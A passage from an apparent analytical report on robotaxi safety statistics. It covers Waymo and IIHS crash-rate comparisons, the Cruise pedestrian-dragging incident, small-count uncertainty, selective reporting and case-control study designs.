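The top two rows cover rear-end crashes between two vehicles. Each such crash has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers have the same rate in both roles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 22 crashes in each role. They had 2 as the car behind and 13 as the car in front. This fits a system that keeps its distance from the car ahead but has limited influence over the driver behind it.

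Cyclists are the only group with a ratio above 1. The IIHS analysis found 19% more cyclist crashes than at the human rate, which seems to conflict with the other analysis's finding of 86% fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS result rests on three crashes, where about 2.5 would have occurred at the human rate, so it is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also note that companies must report any crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist, however slight, so very minor contacts are more likely to appear in the automated data.

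Most of the conflict comes from the different human baselines. IIHS uses 0.05 police-reported cyclist crashes per million miles, while Waymo's baseline works out to about 0.24 injury crashes, almost five times as high. Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's baseline gives the most weight to dense neighborhoods, where more people cycle.

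Comparing Waymo's later injury counts with the IIHS rates is a harsher test. Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with about 14 expected at the IIHS rate. That is roughly a third fewer, a difference that chance could explain. It had 7 with pedestrians, about 70% fewer than the roughly 23 expected. The comparison is rough because it compares injury crashes with all police-reported crashes, though most reported collisions with pedestrians or cyclists involve an injury. Waymo's advantage for pedestrians therefore seems well supported, but the size of its advantage for cyclists depends on how many cyclists its cars meet, which nobody has measured.

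### Comparing the mix of crashes without mileage

Jang's comparison of crash mix produces share ratios and requires no mileage data. For human drivers, he used a national sample of police-reported crashes, limited to conditions like those in which automated cars drive.

Of the 828 automated crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 were driverless under the broader of Jang's two definitions. A language model sorted the companies' descriptions into the federal crash types. Because companies report many minor crashes, Jang selected comparable crashes in five ways, three based on objective signs of severity and two on whether a reasonable person would have told the police. In a sixth version, he reweighted the human crashes to reflect the conditions of automated driving. He ran all six versions under both definitions of "driverless", which gave twelve comparisons.

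Two differences appeared in all twelve. Under the broader definition, turn-across-path crashes, in which a car turns across the path of another (typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic), made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Both ranges were lower under the narrower definition, which covers almost only Waymo.

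The single-vehicle result is the stronger of the two because federal report forms record collisions with poles and other fixed objects. Jang checked the language model's classifications against those entries and found that it had identified every single-vehicle crash but had wrongly included some others. Correcting these errors lowers the ratios to between 0.16 and 0.48, so the errors had made the difference look smaller than it was.

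No such check exists for turn-across-path crashes, because the forms show where the cars touched and not which way they were heading. Jang tried two indirect checks:

- If the model never applied the label wrongly, it would have to miss more than half of all turn-across-path crashes to create the difference by error alone. That is possible but unlikely for a model whose crash-type labels were right about 74% of the time.
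- The forms do record whether a car was turning left or making a U-turn. Counting every such crash with another motor vehicle as turn-across-path gives an upper limit for the automated share. It is 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share in the ordinary comparisons, but 1.24 times after reweighting the human crashes. Including crashes with unclear movements pushes the limit above 1 in nine of the ten ordinary comparisons across both definitions.

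A limit above 1 does not contradict the finding, since the limit counts many crashes that were really of other types, but it does mean that the finding depends on how the model classified the companies' descriptions. Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections is partly independent support, because a type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total rate must also make up a smaller share of all crashes. But intersection crashes include those involving cars going straight through, so the figure doesn't isolate left turns.

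In an earlier study that seems to conflict with this result, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that vehicles with driving automation had almost twice the odds of an accident when turning as human-driven vehicles in matched conditions. The two results can't be compared directly because, as Jang explains, the earlier study's data mixed automated driving systems with driver assistance and grouped all kinds of turn together.

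Multiplying a share ratio by the overall crash rate ratio gives the rate ratio for that kind of crash. If the IIHS overall ratio of 0.32 applied to Jang's sample, his range for single-vehicle crashes would imply rates of 0.06 to 0.18 times the human rate. The IIHS estimate for single-vehicle crashes, 0.15, falls inside that range. The agreement is only approximate because IIHS counted only motor vehicles, so its category can include a car that hit a pedestrian, while Jang's excludes crashes with pedestrians. His sample also includes companies whose overall ratio is unknown.

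### Who is at risk in the crash

Teoh and colleagues found that someone was or may have been hurt in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo car (19%) and 15 of the 33 with someone aboard (45%). The rest caused only property damage.

If the empty cars had carried people and caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes. Its injury ratio would rise from 0.19 to about 0.26, a reduction of 74% instead of 81%. Jang's estimate that occupancy explains about 42% of the severity gap is compatible with this smaller change, because it concerns how often a crash injures someone, and most of Waymo's advantage comes from crashing less often.

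Empty seats bias any comparison of driving skill, but for policy they can be a real benefit, depending on what the robotaxi replaces. A human taxi driver is at risk on every mile, even without a passenger, so removing the driver is a real benefit. A private car makes no empty trips to collect its next passenger, so a robotaxi that replaces one adds empty miles. Those miles put other people at risk but lower the robotaxi's injury rate per mile.

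Suppose a fleet drives half its miles empty, and has 1 injury crash per million miles with passengers aboard and 0.5 per million miles when empty. Its overall rate is 0.75 per million miles, 38% lower than a rate of 1.2 for private cars. But the fleet drives two miles for every mile it carries passengers. Counting crashes on the empty miles, it has 1.5 injury crashes for every million miles it carries passengers, 25% more than private cars would have had on the same trips.

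One way around the problem is to count harm to people outside the automated car, which does not depend on whether anyone is riding in it. Waymo's airbag figures allow a rough estimate. Crashes that set off an airbag in Waymo's own car were 95% below the human baseline. Subtracting these from crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle leaves about 67 in which only someone else's airbag went off, 55% fewer than the roughly 149 expected. The reduction in harm therefore appears smaller for people in other vehicles than for people in the robotaxi. This fits with other drivers often running into Waymo's cars, since frontal airbags usually go off in the vehicle that does the hitting.

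### Being hit and causing a crash

All these rates count crashes regardless of who was at fault. IIHS also judged the automated car's role in the 159 police-reportable crashes from all companies. The car struck the other party in 22 of them and was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23, about 14% each.

The researchers found 10 crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.20 per million, in which Waymo's driverless cars may have been the main contributor. If one driver is mainly responsible for each human crash, and an average crash involves 1.78 vehicles, human drivers are mainly responsible for about 2.3 crashes per million miles. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate would then be about 0.09, which is much lower than the 0.32 for all crashes and the same as the ratio for hitting another car from behind.

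That estimate relies on the companies' own accounts. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' descriptions classified only 7 of them the same way, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only the contact. A human reader may be less influenced by a company's wording, but the result is a reason to be wary of judging blame from these descriptions.

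A car can also contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits it, such as by stopping unexpectedly. In Jang's data, automated cars were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. Some of the automated cars may have stopped in time to make an impending collision less severe, and others may have stopped in an awkward place, but the crash data alone can't separate the two. In rear-end crashes, where sudden braking is often suspected, automated cars were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones.

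Mechanical failures make it even harder to assign blame. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from several months in 2025 and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The driving software made no error, but a passenger would still want that crash in the total, because the company is responsible for the whole vehicle, and human baselines include crashes caused by worn tires and bad brakes.

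### The Cruise dragging

Some automated failures have no close human counterpart. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet beneath it.

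Most drivers who had just hit someone would know that the person might be under the car. A crash count would show this event only as one pedestrian crash that a human driver started. A harm-weighted count would also show how severe the injuries were, but not that the car had made them worse by moving off.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It estimated that, before the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million driverless miles. At that rate, the same fault would be expected to cause between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles Waymo has now driven.

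How a crash is described in the database also matters. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and NHTSA later obtained a consent order against the company for failing to report the crash fully. Teoh and colleagues call this crash and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona "infamous", and say they were enough to shut down whole programs. Both affected public confidence far more than a crash rate would justify. That reaction is partly sensible, because one crash can expose a fault shared by every car in a fleet.

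### Hazards without a crash

Crash rates miss dangerous driving that ends without contact, such as passing stopped school buses, which led Waymo to issue a software recall in 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. Waymo says police have issued it no citations since March.

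Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Surveys in which American school bus drivers count violations on a single day imply about 40 million illegal passes a year, or about 12 per million miles over the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that vehicles travel. At that rate, human drivers would make about 3,400 illegal passes over the distance Waymo has driven without a driver. Waymo's total is not public, but it would have to be higher than that to exceed the human average. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how often either group meets a stopped bus. It is more worrying that Waymo's vehicles kept passing stopped buses illegally after a repair that was supposed to prevent it.

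Robotaxis can also do harm without crashing. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases in 2023 of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of a fire station or driving into an emergency scene. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't be linked to the robotaxi in any crash database. A human driver who blocks a fire engine can usually respond to a shout or a wave, so a robotaxi fleet could do more harm of this kind than human drivers while having a far better crash record.

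Waymo's crash count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even when someone alleges that the car contributed. Police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the human data are consistent with this. But if an automated car stops suddenly and two drivers swerve into each other, the comparison omits the automated car's part in the crash. Adding such hazards to a harm total would require knowing how often they occur, how often they lead to injury and how the human rates compare, and for most of them all three are unknown.

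### Whether fewer deaths can justify more risk for some

Suppose automated cars cut road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 70. Deaths among people in cars fall from 80 to 45, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise from 20 to 25, so people outside the cars face 25% more risk. Weighting crashes by severity does not settle whether this is acceptable, because all the harms being compared are deaths.

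Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, give the best-known calculation in favor of judging by the total. They modeled American road deaths under several hundred sets of assumptions, comparing a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) go further in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots*, arguing that society should stop letting people drive once automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

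Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues (2020), an expert group advising the European Commission, do not think the total is a sufficient test. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, they recommend that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Philip Koopman and William Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly hold that a lower average does not excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable people. On these views, the city in the example should not accept the trade, at least until the cars stop endangering pedestrians.

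The disagreement is about whether a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another. A pedestrian gets none of the convenience of the ride, has not agreed to the risk and is not protected by a car. Those who defend using the total can answer that most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, so many of them would be safer overall. This answer is weaker for people who never ride in cars, including many who are too poor to. Defenders can also say that refusing the trade means 30 more deaths a year, and that those victims have not agreed to their risk either.

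A weaker objection is that automation changes who dies even if every group's risk falls. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2013) observed in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* that if automation halved road deaths, some of the people still killed would have survived under human driving. But almost any safety measure, including a new traffic light, changes who dies, so that alone can't be a reason to reject a safety measure.

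The rule that no group may lose is hard to apply because, with enough categories (such as pedestrians at dusk), some group will appear worse off by chance. The rule therefore needs a short list of groups fixed in advance and enough miles to measure each one. For Waymo, the conflict does not seem to arise for pedestrians, whose injuries are well below both human baselines. Cyclists need closer attention because their apparent gain is much smaller under the less favorable baseline. For companies that publish no mileage, nobody can calculate the rates the rule requires.

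Airbags offer a precedent for a less absolute position. In the 1990s they saved far more people than they killed, but the deaths they caused were concentrated among children and small adults. IIHS counts more than 290 people killed by inflating frontal airbags between 1990 and 2008. American regulators accepted the overall benefit and kept airbags, but they also worked to reduce the harm to children. They told parents to put children in the back seat, allowed manufacturers to make airbags less forceful, and later required gentler designs.

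## Small numbers, rare deaths and selective reporting

Deaths are the most important outcome in a safety record and the hardest to measure, because even bad drivers rarely kill anyone. A fleet can drive for years before it has had enough fatal crashes to judge whether it is safer than human drivers. Small counts also vary widely by chance, so it is easy to find a favorable number and report only that one.

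### The error in a small count

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of crashes over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The exact 95% interval for a count of *k* crashes runs from the value of *m* that gives a 2.5% chance of *k* or more crashes to the value that gives a 2.5% chance of *k* or fewer.

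| Crashes observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by the fleet's miles gives an interval for its crash rate, and dividing them by the number of crashes expected at the human rate gives an interval for the rate ratio. More human data would hardly narrow the interval for the ratio, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the fleet's own small count. For example, Waymo's fleet had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and extending the human baseline beyond 100 million miles barely changes the interval for its reduction in crashes.

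A count of zero has a convenient shortcut. The chance of no crashes is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. This gives the "rule of three":

upper limit of the rate = 3 ÷ miles driven without an event

After 100 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. The table lists 3.7 instead of 3 because its 95% interval is two-sided, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper limit instead of 5%.

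### No fatal crashes in 50 million miles

The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have 1.1 involvements in its 50 million miles, and it had none. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none over the same distance.

By the rule of three, Waymo's true fatal crash rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate. Teoh and colleagues list the rate ratio for fatal crashes as 0.00, without a confidence interval. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for evidence that the cars do not kill people. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher than the human rate in those cities.

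### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to the national rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore about 8.8 billion miles.

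Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before they launched a service. That still holds for a new company, but Waymo's commercial service has since driven almost the whole distance their test requires. Its total reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, up about 50 million in three months. But the test also requires that nobody die, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

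### Serious crashes through June 2026

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more events to count. It reports 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human baseline, and 55 fewer crashes. Those two figures are enough to recover the counts:

- Expected crashes: 55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58
- Actual crashes: 58 − 55 = 3

The city figures agree. They imply one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

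The Poisson limits for a count of 3 are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing them by 58 gives rate ratios of 0.01 and 0.15, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Chance cannot explain a gap between 3 and 58, but it leaves the size of the advantage uncertain. Waymo also expresses the result as "20x fewer" crashes, but the interval runs from about 7 to more than 90 times fewer.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes has risen with each recent release. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles, which implies 3 serious crashes where the human benchmark predicts 38. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% over 220 million miles, or 3 against 50. The percentage rose because the implied count stayed at 3 while the miles grew. This is weak evidence that the cars are getting safer, because a fleet with a constant 92% reduction would have had a one in five chance of adding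 no serious crashes over the latest 100 million miles.

### Who has died, and who contributed

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. News reports describe at least three deaths in crashes involving its driverless cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** An empty Waymo car had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. According to Waymo, a speeding SUV with a human driver then crashed into them from behind. The pileup involved six cars and left one person dead and five injured. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
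- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a Forbes columnist who considered Waymo "apparently not at fault", and notes that he used to advise the company.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Police said that a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This crash is outside both the cities and the dates in Waymo's published comparison.

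In all three accounts, a human driver or rider caused the initial collision. That is reassuring about the software, although much of the information comes from Waymo or early police statements.

Less severe crashes follow a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo car from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one. Four were mixed or unclear, and two involved no contact with the Waymo car.

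One of those two could easily have killed someone. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, though the car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's published crash rates exclude collisions in which nothing touches its car, so they would have left out this crash even if the people in the truck had died.

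The San Francisco and Tempe deaths fall within Waymo's published data. At the IIHS human rate, 271 million miles would have produced about 6 involvements in fatal crashes, compared with the 2 known. The rate ratio is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.21. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had two or fewer involvements about 6% of the time. This suggests fewer deaths but does not yet prove it, and any fatal crash missing from the count would weaken the evidence.

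The count of three serious crashes is also open to question, given the known cases. According to the IIHS data, Waymo had reported two driverless crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024, and the two fatal crashes bring the total to four. A federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a fifth, in June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries.

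The totals can differ because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo cannot get the police report before publication, it marks the case "unknown", so the latest months are the most likely to be incomplete. Counting all five known cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Even if ten serious crashes were missing, the count would be 13 against 58, still a 78% reduction. The human count is also incomplete because police miss some serious injuries and Waymo does not adjust its baseline for them.

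### The national death rate as a yardstick

Public discussion often compares robotaxis with the national death rate, which Scanlon and colleagues put at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, based on 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced 3.3 deaths, little more than half of the 6 fatal-crash involvements expected at the IIHS rate.

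Part of the gap arises because the national rate is based on deaths, while the IIHS rate is based on vehicles in fatal crashes. The San Francisco pileup, for example, adds one death to the national count and six vehicles to the IIHS count.

The national rate also averages over rural highways, freeways and city streets, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas. That rate appears to be too low for those areas, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

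### Predicting deaths from more common crashes

When deaths are too rare to count, researchers can use a surrogate outcome, a more common event that stands in for the rare one. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes might be expected to have 80% fewer deaths. Whether it does depends on the mix of crashes:

fatal crash rate = Σ (rate of each crash type × share of those crashes that kill)

A fall in crashes implies an equal percentage fall in fatal crashes if the system reduces every type of crash by the same proportion, and if each type is as likely to be fatal as it is with a human driver. Suppose human drivers have 80 low-speed crashes, of which 1 in 1,000 is fatal, and 20 high-speed crashes, of which 1 in 100 is fatal, for an average of 0.28 fatal crashes. A system that cuts the low-speed crashes to 20 and leaves the high-speed ones unchanged has 60% fewer crashes but only 21% fewer fatal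 ones. If a second system instead cuts the high-speed crashes to 1 and has as many low-speed crashes as the human drivers, its total falls by 19% and its fatal crashes fall by 68%.

Waymo's two known fatal crashes allow a rough test. The table multiplies the 6 involvements expected at the human rate by each surrogate's rate ratio.

| Surrogate outcome | Rate ratio | Fatal crashes predicted | Chance of two or more |
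|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 0.32 | 1.9 | 57% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 0.18 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 4% |

Two fatal crashes are about what the IIHS ratio predicts. That count is compatible with the reduction in injury crashes but fits poorly with a 95% reduction. Two events are too few to rule out a 95% reduction, but it isn't safe to assume that the figure applies to deaths.

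The mix of crash types suggests why it might not. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 100 airbag crashes of three types combined: front-to-rear, head-on and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. They had 62. For all other types, the expected number was 327 and they had 17. Waymo therefore had 38% fewer crashes than expected in the first group and 95% fewer in the second. Both known deaths in the data came from crashes that began when someone hit a vehicle from behind, which belong to the group where Waymo's advantage is smaller. Even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit by a speeding SUV while waiting at a red light.

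There are also good reasons to expect a large reduction in deaths. Waymo's software replaces drivers who may be drunk, texting or asleep, and Waymo designs it to obey speed limits. Drunk and speeding drivers are involved in a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, so removing them should reduce deaths by a larger percentage than minor crashes. Waymo has also had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, while human drivers would have had 54 over the same distance. A reduction in deaths is therefore likely, but measuring its size will require more miles of driving.

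### How correct numbers can mislead

A company can give a false impression by choosing which true figures to publish. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, warn that this risk grows as data accumulate, because more data can be divided in more ways.

Testing many outcomes is the easiest way to get a false result. A test at the usual 95% confidence level finds a difference 5% of the time when none exists. If a fleet drove exactly like people, and researchers tested 11 crash types for both injuries and airbag deployments, at least one of the 22 tests would show a false difference 68% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Such false differences matter for small categories and single cities, where a few crashes determine the result, but they cannot explain Waymo's main results, such as 15 intersection injury crashes compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

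Repeated testing has a similar effect, even with only one outcome. If researchers check accumulating data five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. Waymo published at least nine releases between September 2024 and September 2026, but it kept publishing after its results became significant, which removes most of this problem. It plans to compare deaths once it has driven far enough to expect a significant result. That is sound if mileage alone sets the date, but waiting for a favorable count would make the comparison misleading.

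A company can also make its record look safer by choosing which dates to report. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and averages four serious crashes a quarter. Over two years, there is a 54% chance that at least one quarter will have one serious crash or none. The company could accurately report that quarter as a reduction of at least 75% from the human rate.

Scanlon and colleagues describe several legitimate ways to choose which miles to count, including all miles to date, the miles of one software version and a rolling window of recent miles. They recommend choosing one before looking at the results. Waymo's headline figure uses all its miles, which prevents it from picking a good quarter but can hide a recent decline in safety. Outsiders can check for such a decline by subtracting one release's totals from the next's. Waymo reported 707 fewer injury crashes in its data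 for March 2026. Between those data and the data for June, it had about 134 fewer injury crashes than the roughly 162 expected, a reduction of about 83%. Its recent record therefore does not seem to be worse than its long-run average.

Changing which outcomes are reported can also make a record look better. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page in June 2025 because California's data omit many crashes without injuries. Later that year, it announced that it would stop comparing crashes with any amount of property damage. Its reason was the amended federal order, which requires companies to report crashes with damage of $1,000 or less only in certain cases, such as when their own car hits something, a rule that no human data follow.

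Both reasons are sound, but the changes also removed two of the measures on which Waymo had looked least impressive. In October 2024, however, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity that appeared only in the crash descriptions, which could only increase its number of injury crashes.

Companies also decide whether to publish at all, and Waymo chose to share its data, so the published record of automated driving is largely Waymo's. Apollo Go, a large Chinese robotaxi service, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government releases no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. Companies with bad safety records have more reason to withhold data, though withholding it is not evidence of a bad record.

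### Safeguards against selection

Waymo's researchers have an obvious interest in a favorable result. They propose several safeguards, and the company follows most of them.

One safeguard against selective reporting is to publish the human baseline before comparing the fleet with it. Scanlon and colleagues recommend doing this before the fleet has driven many miles, and stating in advance the outcomes, the data, the corrections and the mileage needed for a statistically significant result. Waymo has already published human baselines for fatal crashes, which makes it harder for the company to choose a more favorable one later. But it added its correction for location in October 2024, after more than 20 million driverless miles. The correction was justified, but Waymo had not committed to it in advance, and it usually raises the human crash rate.

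Downloadable data let outsiders repeat the calculations. Waymo publishes its miles by location, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, its comparisons with human drivers, and earlier versions of these files. Mistakes are also easier to spot when earlier versions stay available. In January 2025, Waymo disclosed that one file had marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although its published rates had used the right numbers.

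Nobody can tell from the files alone whether Waymo left out crashes or overstated its miles. IIHS thinks companies are more likely than private drivers to report every qualifying crash because breaking the federal order carries business risks, but Cruise still filed an incomplete report of its 2023 pedestrian crash. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to make an ordinary injury-crash rate look like an 82% reduction.

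Peer review is a weaker check because reviewers seldom audit a company's raw records, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that flawed studies get through. Independent reviewers approved the papers that set out Waymo's methods, and the quarterly updates apply those methods to new data.

The independent IIHS study is the most persuasive safeguard. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes without using Waymo's correction for location, so Waymo's 82% figure is unlikely to be a product of its choice of methods. The IIHS study cannot confirm Waymo's results for the rarest outcomes, because its sample contained only two Waymo crashes with injuries reported as serious and none with a death.

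## Study designs that make the groups more alike

Standardization corrects a comparison after the data have been collected. Researchers can also try to make the two groups alike from the start, by pairing individual crashes or deciding at random who gets the automated system.

### Matching automated crashes with human ones

In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls), and look for exposures that are more common among the cases. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, adapted this design to crashes. They assembled 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. They used automated crashes as cases and matched each with five controls, which were human crashes at the same place,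 day of the week and time of day. They reported that automated vehicles had 5.25 times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning.

Every vehicle in this study crashed, so the odds describe the mix of crashes and not the chance of having one. If both groups spend the same share of their driving in turns, then:

odds ratio for turning = rate ratio when turning ÷ rate ratio the rest of the time

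Suppose human drivers have 20 crashes while turning and 80 other crashes. Over the same driving, an automated system has 10 while turning and 20 others. It has half as many turning crashes and a quarter as many other crashes, but its odds ratio for turning is (10 / 20) ÷ (20 / 80) = 2. A dangerous system with 40 turning crashes and 320 others would have an odds ratio of 0.5. If the automated fleet makes more turns per mile than the human drivers, as robotaxis circling downtown blocks may, its odds ratio rises even though it drives no worse.

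The publisher's press release, which Scimex ran as *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, said that autonomous vehicles "were involved in fewer accidents" in most scenarios. The study's design cannot show that. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding call a direct comparison "still not viable" because the two groups drive such different distances. By the mileage they collected, autonomous vehicles would look worse. California's test vehicles had 150 crashes in 6.0 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million, while human drivers had 187,211 in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million (the supplement prints 0.05, apparently a slip). That comparison is just as misleading, because companies reported crashes with any damage, while the human count includes only crashes that hurt or killed someone.

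### What the mixture of systems does to the odds

The 2,100 crashes include 1,099 involving Level 4 vehicles and 1,001 involving driver assistance, which people use mostly on highways and in all weather. Pooling the two groups can reverse a finding. Rain was falling in 3% of the Level 4 crashes that the researchers matched, compared with 5% of the human crashes. In the pooled crashes the figure was 11%, which on its own would suggest that automation copes badly with rain.

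Abdel-Aty and Ding's published odds avoid this problem because they use only Level 4 crashes, 548 in all, from California. Jang cites the mixture as one reason his finding on turns differs from theirs, but it affects their descriptive figures, not their odds. The matched sample may still mix automated and human driving. In the full data, a person was driving the Level 4 car in 72% of the crashes in which it ran into the back of another vehicle. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not report removing such crashes from the matched sample, so some of the "automated" cases may be human errors.

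The statistical model raises further doubts. The table compares its odds ratios with those that follow from the raw shares of crashes.

| Condition | Share of 548 automated crashes | Share of all human crashes | Odds ratio from raw shares | Odds ratio from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.98 |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 |
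| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Matching can legitimately change an estimate because it compares the automated fleet's crashes with human crashes on the same streets at the same hours, rather than with the average California crash. But the changes here are very large for such small counts. The dawn and dusk result is based on about 14 automated crashes, and the result for running off the road on about 10. Matching on time of day also removes most of the variation in daylight, since two crashes at the same hour usually happen in similar light. Abdel-Aty and Ding report the shares for all the human crashes but not for the roughly 2,740 matched controls, so readers cannot tell which step changed the odds so much. The results for twilight and turning justify further investigation but do not establish that automated cars perform poorly in those situations.

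A stronger version of the design would take its controls from driving that did not end in a crash. The SHRP 2 camera study did this for human drivers by sampling random moments of ordinary driving. With such samples from both groups, researchers could compare how often each group crashes while turning with how often it turns.

### Using struck cars as a stand-in for miles

Quasi-induced exposure uses crash data to estimate each group's share of driving when mileage data are missing. The method treats struck vehicles as a random sample of traffic, so a group that does 10% of the driving should make up about 10% of struck vehicles. If that group makes up only 1% of striking vehicles, it hits others a tenth as often as its share of traffic would predict.

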